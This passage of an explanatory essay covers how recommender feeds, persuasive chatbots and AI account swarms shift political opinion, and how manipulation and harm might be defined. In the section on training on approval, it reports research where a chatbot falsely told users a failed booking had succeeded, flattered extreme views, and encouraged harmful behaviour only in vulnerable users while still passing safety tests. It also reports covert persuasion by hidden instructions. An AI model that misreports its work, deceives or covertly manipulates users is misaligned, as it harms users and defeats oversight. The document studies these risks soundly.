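- If the elite does nothing now, switching policy next year would mean moving support by 20 points, which costs as much as the policy is worth. Its expected loss is half of 1, or 0.5.
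- If it lowers support to about 63 per cent now, that costs 0.11. A switch next year would then cost 0.44, or 0.22 on average, since it is needed only half the time. The total is 0.33.

The elite therefore works to weaken support for a policy it currently favours, because a public near an even split is easy to tip either way. Kunievsky proves that a single elite in this model either leaves opinion alone or moves it towards 50 per cent.

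Cheaper persuasion speeds this up. If persuasion cost four times as much in the example, the elite would leave support at 70 per cent. As costs fall, the elite intervenes over a wider range of starting opinions and moves people further at each step. Kunievsky argues that AI is lowering these costs by making persuasive messages cheap to write, test and personalise.

The result changes if two elites take turns in power and always want opposite policies. An evenly split public is then a danger to whoever is in power, because the other side can tip it just as cheaply. The ruling elite may therefore build a majority so large that overturning it isn't worth the rival's money, which Kunievsky calls a "semi-lock". In the example, 70 per cent support is enough. If persuasion became four times cheaper, the same money would move opinion 40 points, and the elite would need 90 per cent. If it became more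 than about six times cheaper, even unanimous support would not deter the rival. In Kunievsky's simulations of long contests, the public often stays united when persuasion is expensive, but splits evenly when it is very cheap.

These results depend on several assumptions:

- The elite can move support to any level it can afford. People don't resist, and their opinions never change on their own.
- There is one yes-or-no question at a time, and a bare majority decides it.
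- What the elite wants varies at random from one period to the next.
- The cost of persuasion depends only on how far opinion moves, not on the direction.
- In the version with two elites, they alternate in strict order, always disagree and have equally good technology, and only the one in power can persuade.

Kunievsky also defines polarisation as closeness to an even split, which doesn't measure hostility. By this definition, a country calmly divided 50 to 50 over a tax is as polarised as possible, and far more polarised than one where 90 per cent of people despise the other 10. The model also does not specify the elite's motives, so even a benevolent government that expected to change course might keep the public divided.

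Kunievsky's model assumes that the elite's wishes change, and this assumption matters most in judging a platform's owner. An elite that always wants the same policy gains nothing from a divided public, and once it has a majority it has no reason to shrink that majority. An owner devoted to one party or cause would resemble this elite more than Kunievsky's, and would rather persuade everyone than keep them divided. The model applies better to a government that expects to need public support for policies it hasn't yet thought of.

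## How much do chatbots and automated accounts add?

A chatbot can change political opinions more in a few minutes than the feed experiments did in weeks or months, but only if people will discuss politics with it. They rarely do in everyday use, and when researchers hid persuasion in ordinary conversations for eight weeks, opinions barely changed. Researchers know less about automated accounts that pose as members of a community.

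Unlike a feed, which selects from existing posts, a chatbot writes its own messages and answers each user's objections, and it can do this for millions of people at once. Its conversations can also all share the same bias. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a different friend about a new tax, and each friend's bias moves the asker's opinion 2 points up or down a 100-point scale at random (the numbers are invented). The biases mostly cancel out, so average opinion typically moves by 2/√1000, or about 0.06 points. If all 1,000 instead ask a chatbot that moves each of them 2 points in the same direction, average opinion moves by the full 2 points. A bias too small for any one user to notice could therefore shift the average opinion of a whole community.

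### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK, using 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for a set position, and then rated the statement again. On average across versions of the test, the model moved people 9.4 points towards its position, compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking with OpenAI's GPT-4o remained.

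Reading a 200-word message from a model was about two-thirds as persuasive as having a conversation with it. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a message, and GPT-4.5 was 52 per cent more persuasive.

The researchers also compared several ways to make the models more persuasive:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.6 |
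| Using a later GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained further | 3.5 |
| Picking each reply by its predicted effect (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the arguments to the user | 0.4 |

Post-training, which adjusts a model after its initial training on large amounts of text, made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and prompts made them up to 27 per cent more persuasive. Personalisation, which many people fear most, had little effect. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

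The team trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to estimate how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest estimate, much as a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A group could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large company's permission or its best model.

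The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Each extra checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. But the claims became less accurate as their number grew. When the researchers told the later GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the share that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 per cent. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

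Combining the most persuasive settings raised the estimated effect to 15.9 points, and to 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. With those settings, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

### Voters, debaters and petitions

Chatbots can also change how people feel about candidates in a real election. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that supported one of the two leading candidates. They ran the experiments during the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. The conversations changed people's preferences more than video advertisements typically do, and about a third of the effect remained more than a month later.

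Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris voters towards Trump, and pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump voters towards Harris. This kind of persuasion brings opponents' preferences closer together, so a persuasive chatbot doesn't necessarily polarise people.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's views by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

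The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had since practised against it, so its advantage seems to come from how much it can write. That advantage would shrink on a platform with short posts, though the AI could still hold far more conversations than any team of people.

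People may also change their opinions in a survey without acting on them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI increased signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

The strategies that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most petition signatures. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who didn't already support the cause, while signing rose mostly among people who did. A chatbot might therefore get one side of a dispute to act without changing anyone's mind, and an opinion survey wouldn't detect that. But signing a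 petition is easy, so the result doesn't show whether a chatbot could get people to do something demanding or dangerous.

### Hidden persuasion in everyday use

In all of these experiments, researchers chose a subject and paid people to discuss it with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when users choose the subject. They built a general-purpose chatbot and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

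Everyone else used the ordinary version. At the end, some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one survey question as a ballot. Hidden persuasion moved 1 per cent of votes in the intended direction, which is indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation moved 21 per cent.

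Hidden persuasion failed partly because basic income rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned it in only 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten people in the group never saw a mention. The researchers had tried to prevent this by choosing a subject connected to work and money, paying people to have at least ten conversations a week and, after five weeks, adding features that encouraged talk about the economy.

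Even among people who received at least one argument, the estimated effect was only about 0.07 SD. Sentences naming basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical hidden conversation, compared with 212 in a typical open one. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to argue received its arguments more than twice as often as those whose habits gave it the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

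Some users noticed and rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did. They were also less willing to keep using it or recommend it. A company that pushed harder would be more likely to be discovered. Grok's changed instructions, for example, were discovered when they surfaced in unrelated conversations.

The trial doesn't rule out a stronger effect from a more determined company. Velez and colleagues changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train the chatbot to persuade, and could slant its answers when people bring up politics themselves. According to Anthropic, about 5.75 per cent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude in one week of September 2026 touched on politics, policy or social issues, and about 0.51 per cent concerned elections or voting. Slanting all of those answers would reach more people than a campaign on one subject,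 but it would also leave more evidence for outsiders to find.

Even a small effect could matter in a close election. If 30 per cent of voters used a chatbot and it changed one in a hundred of their votes, it would change 0.3 per cent of all votes. That would decide very few elections, but the company running the chatbot would need no canvassers or advertising budget to change those votes.

### Training on approval

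In these experiments, the chatbots argued for a position because researchers told them to. A chatbot can also learn to manipulate people when its designers only want satisfied users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started with a version of Meta's Llama 3 that had had safety training and behaved acceptably in almost every test. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings and repeated the process over several rounds.

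Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether they really wanted to go. In another setting, users asked political questions that revealed their views, and the chatbot learned to agree strongly with those views, however extreme.

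If real chatbots did the same with both sides of a dispute, they would tell each side that it was right. This could push the two groups apart, whereas the chatbots in the election experiments drew voters towards the other side's candidate. Williams and colleagues did not measure whether chatbots changed users' opinions, so this divisive effect is only an inference.

In one experiment, simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. A few had descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they approved when it encouraged the harmful behaviour. The rest, whose descriptions suggested independence, preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sound advice.

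A simple calculation shows why training can lead to this. Suppose a welcome reply scores 1 and an unwelcome one scores −1:

- Sound advice for everyone: 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96
- Encouragement for everyone: 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96
- Encouragement for the vulnerable 2 per cent only: 0.98 + 0.02 = 1

A chatbot that targets vulnerable users scores only slightly higher than an honest one, but the score includes no penalty for targeting. Targeting is also hard to detect, because a random check of 100 conversations would have a 13 per cent chance of including no vulnerable users.

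The conversations had only one or two exchanges, so the chatbot's behavior did not depend on optimizing over a long period, which is what gives a recommender an incentive to change what people want. Adding safety training did little to reduce the harm but improved the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give a company false confidence. Filtering bad conversations out of the training data with another model worked better, but sometimes taught the chatbot subtler manipulation.

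A real chatbot might have more trouble identifying gullible users, because it isn't given descriptions of how gullible they are. But some real chatbots have a lot of information about their users from earlier conversations. Williams and colleagues argue only that a small minority of people might plausibly give ratings like the simulated ones, not that such ratings are typical.

### Competing for an audience

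Competition can have a similar effect. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that an audience would prefer. The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing 20 people with different biographies. It chose between two messages about the same product, candidate or news story, and the researchers trained Qwen and Llama on the winners. In the more successful of the two training methods, they also learned to predict what the audience thought of each message.

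They then compared each trained model with the same model before training. In the table, a win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement, and the last two columns give the share of messages containing disinformation. All the results come from the more successful method.

| Task and model | Win rate over untrained model | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
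| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |

The paper's best-known result, a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation, comes from the first row. The relative increase is large because Qwen rarely produced disinformation before training. Llama improved on the same task while producing less disinformation.

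The paper also reports a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share alongside a 22.3 per cent increase in disinformation, but those two numbers come from different models. Llama had the 4.9 per cent gain, and its disinformation rose by 26.2 per cent. The 22.3 per cent increase came from Qwen, using the other training method.

The models became less truthful even though their instructions were to stick to the facts. Some of the errors were small, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the source gave it as at least 78. The training rewarded whatever the audience preferred and did not penalize falsehood, the same kind of omission that makes a feed promote insults.

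El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the untrained model's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. Whether real voters would reward the more misleading campaign statements remains untested.

### Swarms of invented people

Automated accounts could influence a community by making an opinion look more popular than it is, even without winning an argument. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about groups of AI-controlled accounts that they call swarms. The accounts in a swarm have lasting identities and memories, and pursue a shared goal while writing in different styles. They adapt to people's responses and need little human supervision.

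People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. If a hundred strangers reach the same conclusion independently, their agreement is some evidence for it, but if one person controls all hundred accounts, it is no more evidence than that person's own opinion. A swarm hides the fact that its accounts are not independent. The accounts can also like each other's posts, which helps those posts in a feed that rewards engagement.

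Suppose 100 people in a town's online group comment on a new housing plan, and 40 of them support it. If an operator adds 50 fake accounts that also support it, the plan appears to have 90 supporters out of 150, or 60 per cent. In general, if h real people comment and a share p of them, less than half, agree with the operator, the operator needs more than h(1 − 2p) fake accounts to create a false majority. That is more than 20 accounts in this group, but more than 20,000 in a debate with 100,000 commenters and the same share of support, so small communities are much easier targets.

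This shows how easily a swarm could distort the apparent balance of opinion, but not how many people would change their views. Earlier campaigns give reason to doubt that many would. In 2016 a Russian organisation ran a large campaign on Twitter, but 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that AI could overcome the cost and slowness of human operators. That would help a campaign produce more and better posts, but the campaign would still need to reach people who didn't already agree.

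*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of people and AI agents settled on shared conventions. A small proportion of agents helped the groups agree faster without changing what they agreed on. The strength and content of the agreement, and people's sense that it was their own, did not change steadily in one direction as the proportion of agents changed. A small swarm might have more influence than these agents did if a hostile operator used it to steer the group.

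Swarms of this kind don't yet seem to be common. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, write that there is "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale. Their paper analyses risks in Africa, with case studies of Mali and Ethiopia, and is not a systematic search for campaigns. It distinguishes four levels of automation:

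1. People use AI to write, translate or vary their messages.
2. People direct a network of invented accounts with different identities.
3. AI agents adjust the messages and targets themselves, with less supervision.
4. The agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

The documented cases they cite involve much more human direction than the top level. One state-backed campaign published more articles after it adopted AI, and readers in a survey experiment did not find them less credible. Another report describes a pro-government network on X in Rwanda that used AI. Hackenburg and colleagues' paper on expert persuaders also cites reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to hold text conversations with voters. Such reports establish that people are using these tools, but it is harder to establish that the tools have changed a community's beliefs.

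Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect mixed operations, in which AI writes the text and people supply local knowledge and trusted accounts, to be the more immediate danger. Language models still perform worse in many African languages than in English, which makes automated propaganda in those languages less convincing but also makes automated moderation less effective.

### Rivals, warnings and false beliefs

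Outside an experiment, a chatbot's messages compete with others. Chatbots for both sides persuaded voters in the election experiments, so two campaigns with similar reach might largely cancel each other out. Voters would also hear from friends, journalists and advertisers. This competition gives less protection in a community where one side controls most of what people hear.

Warning people that chatbots may present information selectively can also reduce the chatbots' influence. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found this in two studies with 3,208 people in total, some of whom read a short, general warning before a political conversation with a chatbot.

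But suspicion can also protect false beliefs. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT talk with 2,144 Americans about a mistaken belief each held about economic policy. The conversations corrected people's beliefs, but the correction was 28 per cent smaller when a message had told them that the chatbot was biased against their party. Most of the correction survived, but a politician who wanted supporters to keep a false belief could still gain by attacking the chatbot that corrects it.

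Some of the largest effects of AI persuasion come from correcting false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discussed their evidence for it with GPT-4 Turbo. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent and was still lower two months later. Velez and colleagues cite an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine such trials, a larger effect than they found for an open conversation with AI about basic income. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite other research in which AI also persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories.

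In everyday use, a chatbot's corrections face the same obstacle as its propaganda. It can't talk someone out of a conspiracy theory they never mention, and people who distrust chatbots may not ask one about it.

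## When is a change in a group's beliefs a harm to its members?

A feed or a chatbot can change a group's beliefs without harming its members. Teachers, campaigners and friends also change what people believe and want, often for the better. Chatbots have talked people both out of and into conspiracy theories, and either way the person may be glad of the change.

It is hard to decide whether to judge a change in someone's beliefs by their old views or their new ones. Almost any conversion is a loss according to the person's old views, even when a racist gives up racism. But if we use the new views, successful indoctrination counts as a benefit, because its victims approve of it.

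### Four elements of manipulation

One way around the problem is to look at how the beliefs changed. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four elements that a definition of manipulation might include: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on one definition, and philosophers still disagree about what counts as manipulation even between people.

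A system has an incentive to do something if doing it improves the system's score in training. A feed scored on clicks over months can have an incentive to make its users more predictable, and a chatbot trained on approval can have an incentive to sound authoritative even when it is wrong. Like the simulated recommenders, these systems may not act on their incentives. A chatbot can also learn manipulative habits by imitating novels and web pages, so investigators need to look at its training data as well as its objective.

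Carroll and colleagues say a system has intent if we can understand it as planning how its actions will affect its objective, which doesn't require it to have a mind. One possible test is whether its behaviour changes when its actions would have a different effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender roughly meets this test, since it showed opposing articles to partisans but did not try to polarise the centrist, who wouldn't have reacted. So does the chatbot that learned to encourage drug use only in gullible users. A ranker that promotes insults because it predicts they will get replies fits less well, though its effect on readers could be just as bad.

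Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Someone can know that software ranks their feed without knowing what it ranks higher, and even its engineers may not understand everything it has learned. A chatbot with hidden instructions to argue for a policy is covert, but one that argues for it openly is not.

Carroll and colleagues argue that people who know about an influence and agree to it are being persuaded, while those who know and don't agree are being coerced. This distinction doesn't fit someone who knows that a feed makes them angry and wishes it didn't, but keeps scrolling without being forced to. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that people can be manipulated even if they know what is happening and how it works. This view suits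 feeds better, because if knowing about manipulation were enough to prevent it, a platform could stop manipulating people simply by explaining its algorithm to them.

The last element, harm, is the hardest to define. On one account, an action harms people if they would have been better off overall without it. For a feed, "without it" could mean a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no social media at all, and each comparison could give a different result. For a chatbot, it could mean a more neutral answer or no conversation. Influence can also bypass people's reasoning without seeming to harm them. For example, changing the default on organ donor forms can greatly increase registrations because people tend to keep the default.

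A useful definition of manipulation has to distinguish good changes from bad ones, which again raises the question of whose judgement counts. Some researchers avoid this question by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition would include a program that chooses maths exercises to help students learn.

### Which preferences should count?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this question with a mathematical model in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. AI training usually assumes that a person has one fixed reward function, a rule that scores each of the system's actions by how much the person values it. In their model, the rule depends on the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. The same action can therefore score badly before a change and well after it.

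In the paper's main example, an AI system can turn a man called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The same numbers can describe a feed that draws Bob into a movement that despises a neighbouring community. Each week, the feed either shows him the movement's posts or leaves them out. In this simplified version, one week of posts makes him join and one week without them makes him leave. The table shows how Bob scores each choice.

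| | Feed shows the posts | Feed leaves them out |
|---|---|---|
| Bob outside the movement | −100 | 10 |
| Bob inside the movement | 100 | −100 |

Three simple standards differ only in which version of Bob does the scoring. If a_t is the feed's action in week t, θ_t is Bob's state of mind that week, and T is the end of the period, they are:

current preferences: Σ R(a_t, θ_t)

final preferences: Σ R(a_t, θ_T)

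initial preferences: Σ R(a_t, θ_0)

If Bob starts outside the movement, the totals over ten weeks are:

| Standard | Posts every week | No posts |
|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 100 |
| Final preferences | 1,000 | 100 |
| Initial preferences | −1,000 | 100 |

If we judge the feed by the preferences Bob holds at each moment, it should recruit him whenever the period is longer than two weeks, because his later approval outweighs his first objection. Recommenders that maximise engagement over a long period come closest to this standard. If we judge the feed by his final preferences, it should recruit him even if the period is only one week. Training chatbots on approval resembles the second standard, because people rate a reply after it has had a chance to flatter or mislead them.

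Judging the feed by Bob's initial preferences protects him only because he starts outside the group. If he is already a member when the feed first learns his preferences, the same standard favours showing him the posts every week and winning him back if he drifts away. The standard can also make people miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man dreams of being a poet but would dislike the life. An assistant that served his initial preference would push him into poetry and keep him there.

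Carroll and colleagues compare five other standards, and each has its own problem:

- The feed could serve the preferences Bob would have had without it, which is the idea behind the penalty on preference shifts in the 2022 simulations. But if his friends would have recruited him anyway, this standard favours showing him the posts. It also gives a system no credit for helping people improve on the path they were already on.
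- The feed could serve Bob's current preferences on condition that it doesn't alter how they develop. That protects him, but it would also stop a tutor from giving a student a new interest.
- The feed could consider only the next step. It wouldn't recruit Bob, because the first week of posts scores −100. But if he were already in the movement, it would keep him there, and it could also show people clickbait that they later regret.
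- Someone could decide which version of Bob is right. This works if they choose well, but it gives them the power to decide what he should want.
- The feed could act only if every version of Bob would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing. The Bob outside the movement objects to the posts, so the feed can never show them. When a person's possible selves disagree this strongly, the rule often permits nothing at all.

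A second example shows why a better formula might not solve the problem. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She dislikes the nudge while tired but approves of it once she has energy. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone. No rule based only on these scores can treat the two cases differently. Judging by current or final preferences favours both the nudge and the recruitment, and requiring every version of the person to agree forbids both.

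Any difference must therefore come from facts the scores leave out, such as whether Diana asked for help or whether the movement lied to Bob. The scores also don't measure effects on the neighbours. Even if every version of Bob were happy in the movement, the people it despises could still suffer.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is one correct standard. They are cautiously optimistic, though, that AI systems can help people in acceptable ways without a complete theory of changing preferences, because people already help each other without one.

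### Preferences about preferences

Diana may have signed up for the trainer because she wanted to become someone who enjoys exercise. This is a meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences. Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender needs to know people's meta-preferences, because studying what caused a change can't show whether it was welcome. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and would be glad if a recommender brought this about. People can also care about how a change happens, and may welcome one that comes from learning but not from someone else's deliberate pressure.

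Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film ratings warn viewers about violence. If asked before he joined, Bob would presumably have refused posts that tend to make people hate their neighbours, while Diana might agree to be nudged even when she is tired. Their answers would show a difference between the two cases that can't be seen in their scores.

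This would be hard in practice because the platform would need to predict how a post will change a particular person, and people wouldn't want to answer a question before every post. The 2023 paper on manipulation suggests broader questions, such as how much time people want to spend on Facebook next month. A platform could also ask people later whether they approve of how they have changed. But Bob would say yes, so his later approval can't show that the change was good for him. Requiring approval both before and after would protect him, but it would also block changes that people come to value only through experience.

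Meta-preferences can also change, though Ashton and Franklin think they are more stable than ordinary preferences. A recommender might first make a user want to become more militant, then get the user's consent to the change. The platform also has a conflict of interest, since it loses money when it respects a user's wish to spend less time on it. And there are some wishes it shouldn't grant, such as a wish to become more hateful.

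### A choice nobody can make alone

Consent has another limit in a group, because people can decide whether to use an app but not whether everyone around them does. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference this makes in the experiment where American students priced four weeks without TikTok or Instagram. The experiment tested leaving alone, everyone leaving together, and a situation in between.

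| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user leaves | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
| The researchers have also asked all other participants at the university to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participants at the university leave together | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These are averages for users. Students who didn't use the apps disliked them more, and 83 per cent of TikTok's non-users and 56 per cent of Instagram's would have paid to switch the app off for everyone. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked directly, 57 per cent of all participants said they would prefer a world without TikTok, and 58 per cent said they would prefer one without Instagram.

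The averages also give an estimate of how bad it feels to be left out. Compared with a campus without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off using it alongside everyone else. Being the only one to give it up would leave them another $55 worse off, or $79 in total. Using TikTok is therefore the better of two bad options. For Instagram, the total is $53.

The researchers measured how much they would have to pay each student to leave alone by offering a series of choices between keeping the account and taking a sum of money, until they had narrowed each answer to a $20 range. For leaving together, they told students that one randomly chosen student would decide for all the participants and that the researchers would pay the others what they required. They also ran the experiment with map apps, and only 5 per cent of participants preferred a world without them, so a general dislike of phones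 or technology companies probably doesn't explain the results.

The joint departure never took place because the researchers didn't recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. In Bursztyn and colleagues' 2024 draft, participants put the chance of the Instagram departure going ahead at about 45 per cent on average. Those who thought it more likely put a more negative value on the app, so doubt about the plan may have made the result look weaker than it was.

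The sample is a bigger limitation. The main analysis covered 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users, with only 25 students who didn't use Instagram. About two-thirds of participants were women, the average age was 21, and the surveys took place during the summer holidays, when students may depend more on social media to keep in touch. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to take part in a deactivation study. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39 per cent preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 47 per cent, which is still a large share but no longer a majority.

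The experiment measured how much people valued access, not how their beliefs had changed. But it weakens a common defence of feeds, that people who keep using an app must be content with what it does to their community. The problem also isn't unique to social media. In *Non-User Externalities*, Bursztyn, Fasnacht and colleagues surveyed people about 25 kinds of product and found that harm to non-users was common.

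### Paternalism

One objection is that adults should decide for themselves what to read and believe. If Bob likes his movement, it may seem arrogant for a researcher or a company to call him a victim.

The objection has less force when people say themselves that something is wrong. The students put their own price on TikTok, and nobody told them to dislike it. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) note that many people say they spend more time on social media than they would like. They estimate that addiction drives about a third of social media use, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026). Helping people spend the amount of time they say they want to is hardly paternalistic.

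Someone who is wrong about their neighbours may complain about scrolling too much, but they won't complain about the false belief, because they think it is true. Members' own complaints will therefore reveal wasted time much more readily than indoctrination. It is safer to ask whether the system misled people with false claims, hid its purpose or targeted people who were easy to exploit, since none of these questions requires an outsider to decide what members should believe about politics.

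A platform also cannot avoid the problem by refusing to influence anyone, because it has to put some post first. Even a chronological feed gives an advantage to whoever posts most often.

### Conflict that serves an oppressed group

Hostility can also be justified. Imagine hospital cleaners who have accepted unsafe work for years, until a feed shows them that cleaners elsewhere have won better conditions. They grow angry with their managers, join a union and are later glad they did. If we judge by the preferences they started with, the feed harmed them, and a survey would show that they had become more hostile.

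So more hostility can't by itself count as harm. In the cleaners' case, the posts were true, and the cleaners could check them with colleagues and leave the union if it served them badly. But Bob's recruiters would also say they were exposing oppression. To tell the cases apart, someone has to find out whether the neighbours are doing what the movement claims, and people on opposing sides will often dispute the answer. Carroll and colleagues expect any attempt to define harmful changes in belief to be politically fraught for this sort of reason.

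A feed can harm a group even when the group's cause is just. Suppose a cleaners' union is negotiating with managers, and a feed gives more reach to the cleaners' insults than to their demands. The union may lose the negotiation even as its audience grows. Its members would have reason to object to that ranking, however angry they were with their managers.

### Members who want different things

Members of a community may also disagree about what is good for them. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that in 2026, 46 per cent of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26 per cent preferred algorithmic ones. The heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44 per cent to 38. An earlier YouGov poll found a sharper division by age, with adults under 30 preferring algorithmic feeds by 51 per cent to 30 and older adults preferring chronological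 ones by 57 per cent to 16.

The heaviest users may spend more time on social media because the algorithm suits them, or they may have come to like it because they use it so much. The poll can't distinguish between these explanations, and the second would be an example of the kind of preference change we are trying to judge.

Heavy users also have more influence over a system that learns from behaviour. Suppose that 20 members of a community view 200 posts a day each and the other 80 view 20 each. The 20 heavy users account for 4,000 of the 5,600 views, or 71 per cent. A platform that treated its engagement data as the community's opinion would mostly be using the behaviour of a fifth of its members.

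Letting each person choose a feed would settle part of the disagreement, but people who choose a calmer feed still live among people who don't. Some decisions have to cover everyone, and the result can depend on how preferences are counted. Among the Instagram users in the student experiment, fewer than half put a negative value on the app, so a majority vote would have kept it. But the average value was −$6, so adding up the dollar amounts would have removed it, because those who disliked the app felt more strongly. That average is close to zero and comes from only 235 people, so the sum could easily have been positive. Adding up dollar amounts reflects how strongly people feel, but it also gives more weight to people with more money.

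## Which changes to ranking reduce hostility, and what do they cost?

In trials, a few changes to ranking have slightly reduced hostility between political sides. Some also reduced the time people spent on a platform by up to about a tenth, and others made people's experiences a little worse. Many of these changes are forms of bridging, which means favouring content that people on both sides value.

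### How bridging works

Suppose 100 left-wing and 100 right-wing readers see two posts about a new tax (the numbers are invented). Post A mocks right-wing voters, and post B explains what the tax would cost a typical family.

| | Post A | Post B |
|---|---|---|
| Likes from left-wing readers | 80 | 40 |
| Likes from right-wing readers | 5 | 40 |
| Angry replies from right-wing readers | 30 | 0 |
| Engagement score (one point per like or reply) | 115 | 80 |
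| Bridging score (likes from the less keen side) | 5 | 40 |

Ranking by engagement puts post A first, even if it ignores replies, because post A has 85 likes and post B has 80. Bridging counts only the likes from whichever side gives the post fewer, so it puts post B first by a wide margin.

A real platform has to work out which side people are on. The best-known system that does this is Community Notes, in which users of X write notes to add context to misleading posts and other users rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Its formula predicts each rating, from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful):

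predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i_u is how generous the rater tends to be, f_u is the rater's position on a scale of opinion, and f_n is the note's slant on the same scale. i_n is the part of the note's helpfulness that its slant can't explain. A computer finds the values that best fit all the ratings, and X publishes a note if its i_n is at least 0.40 and the note passes some other checks.

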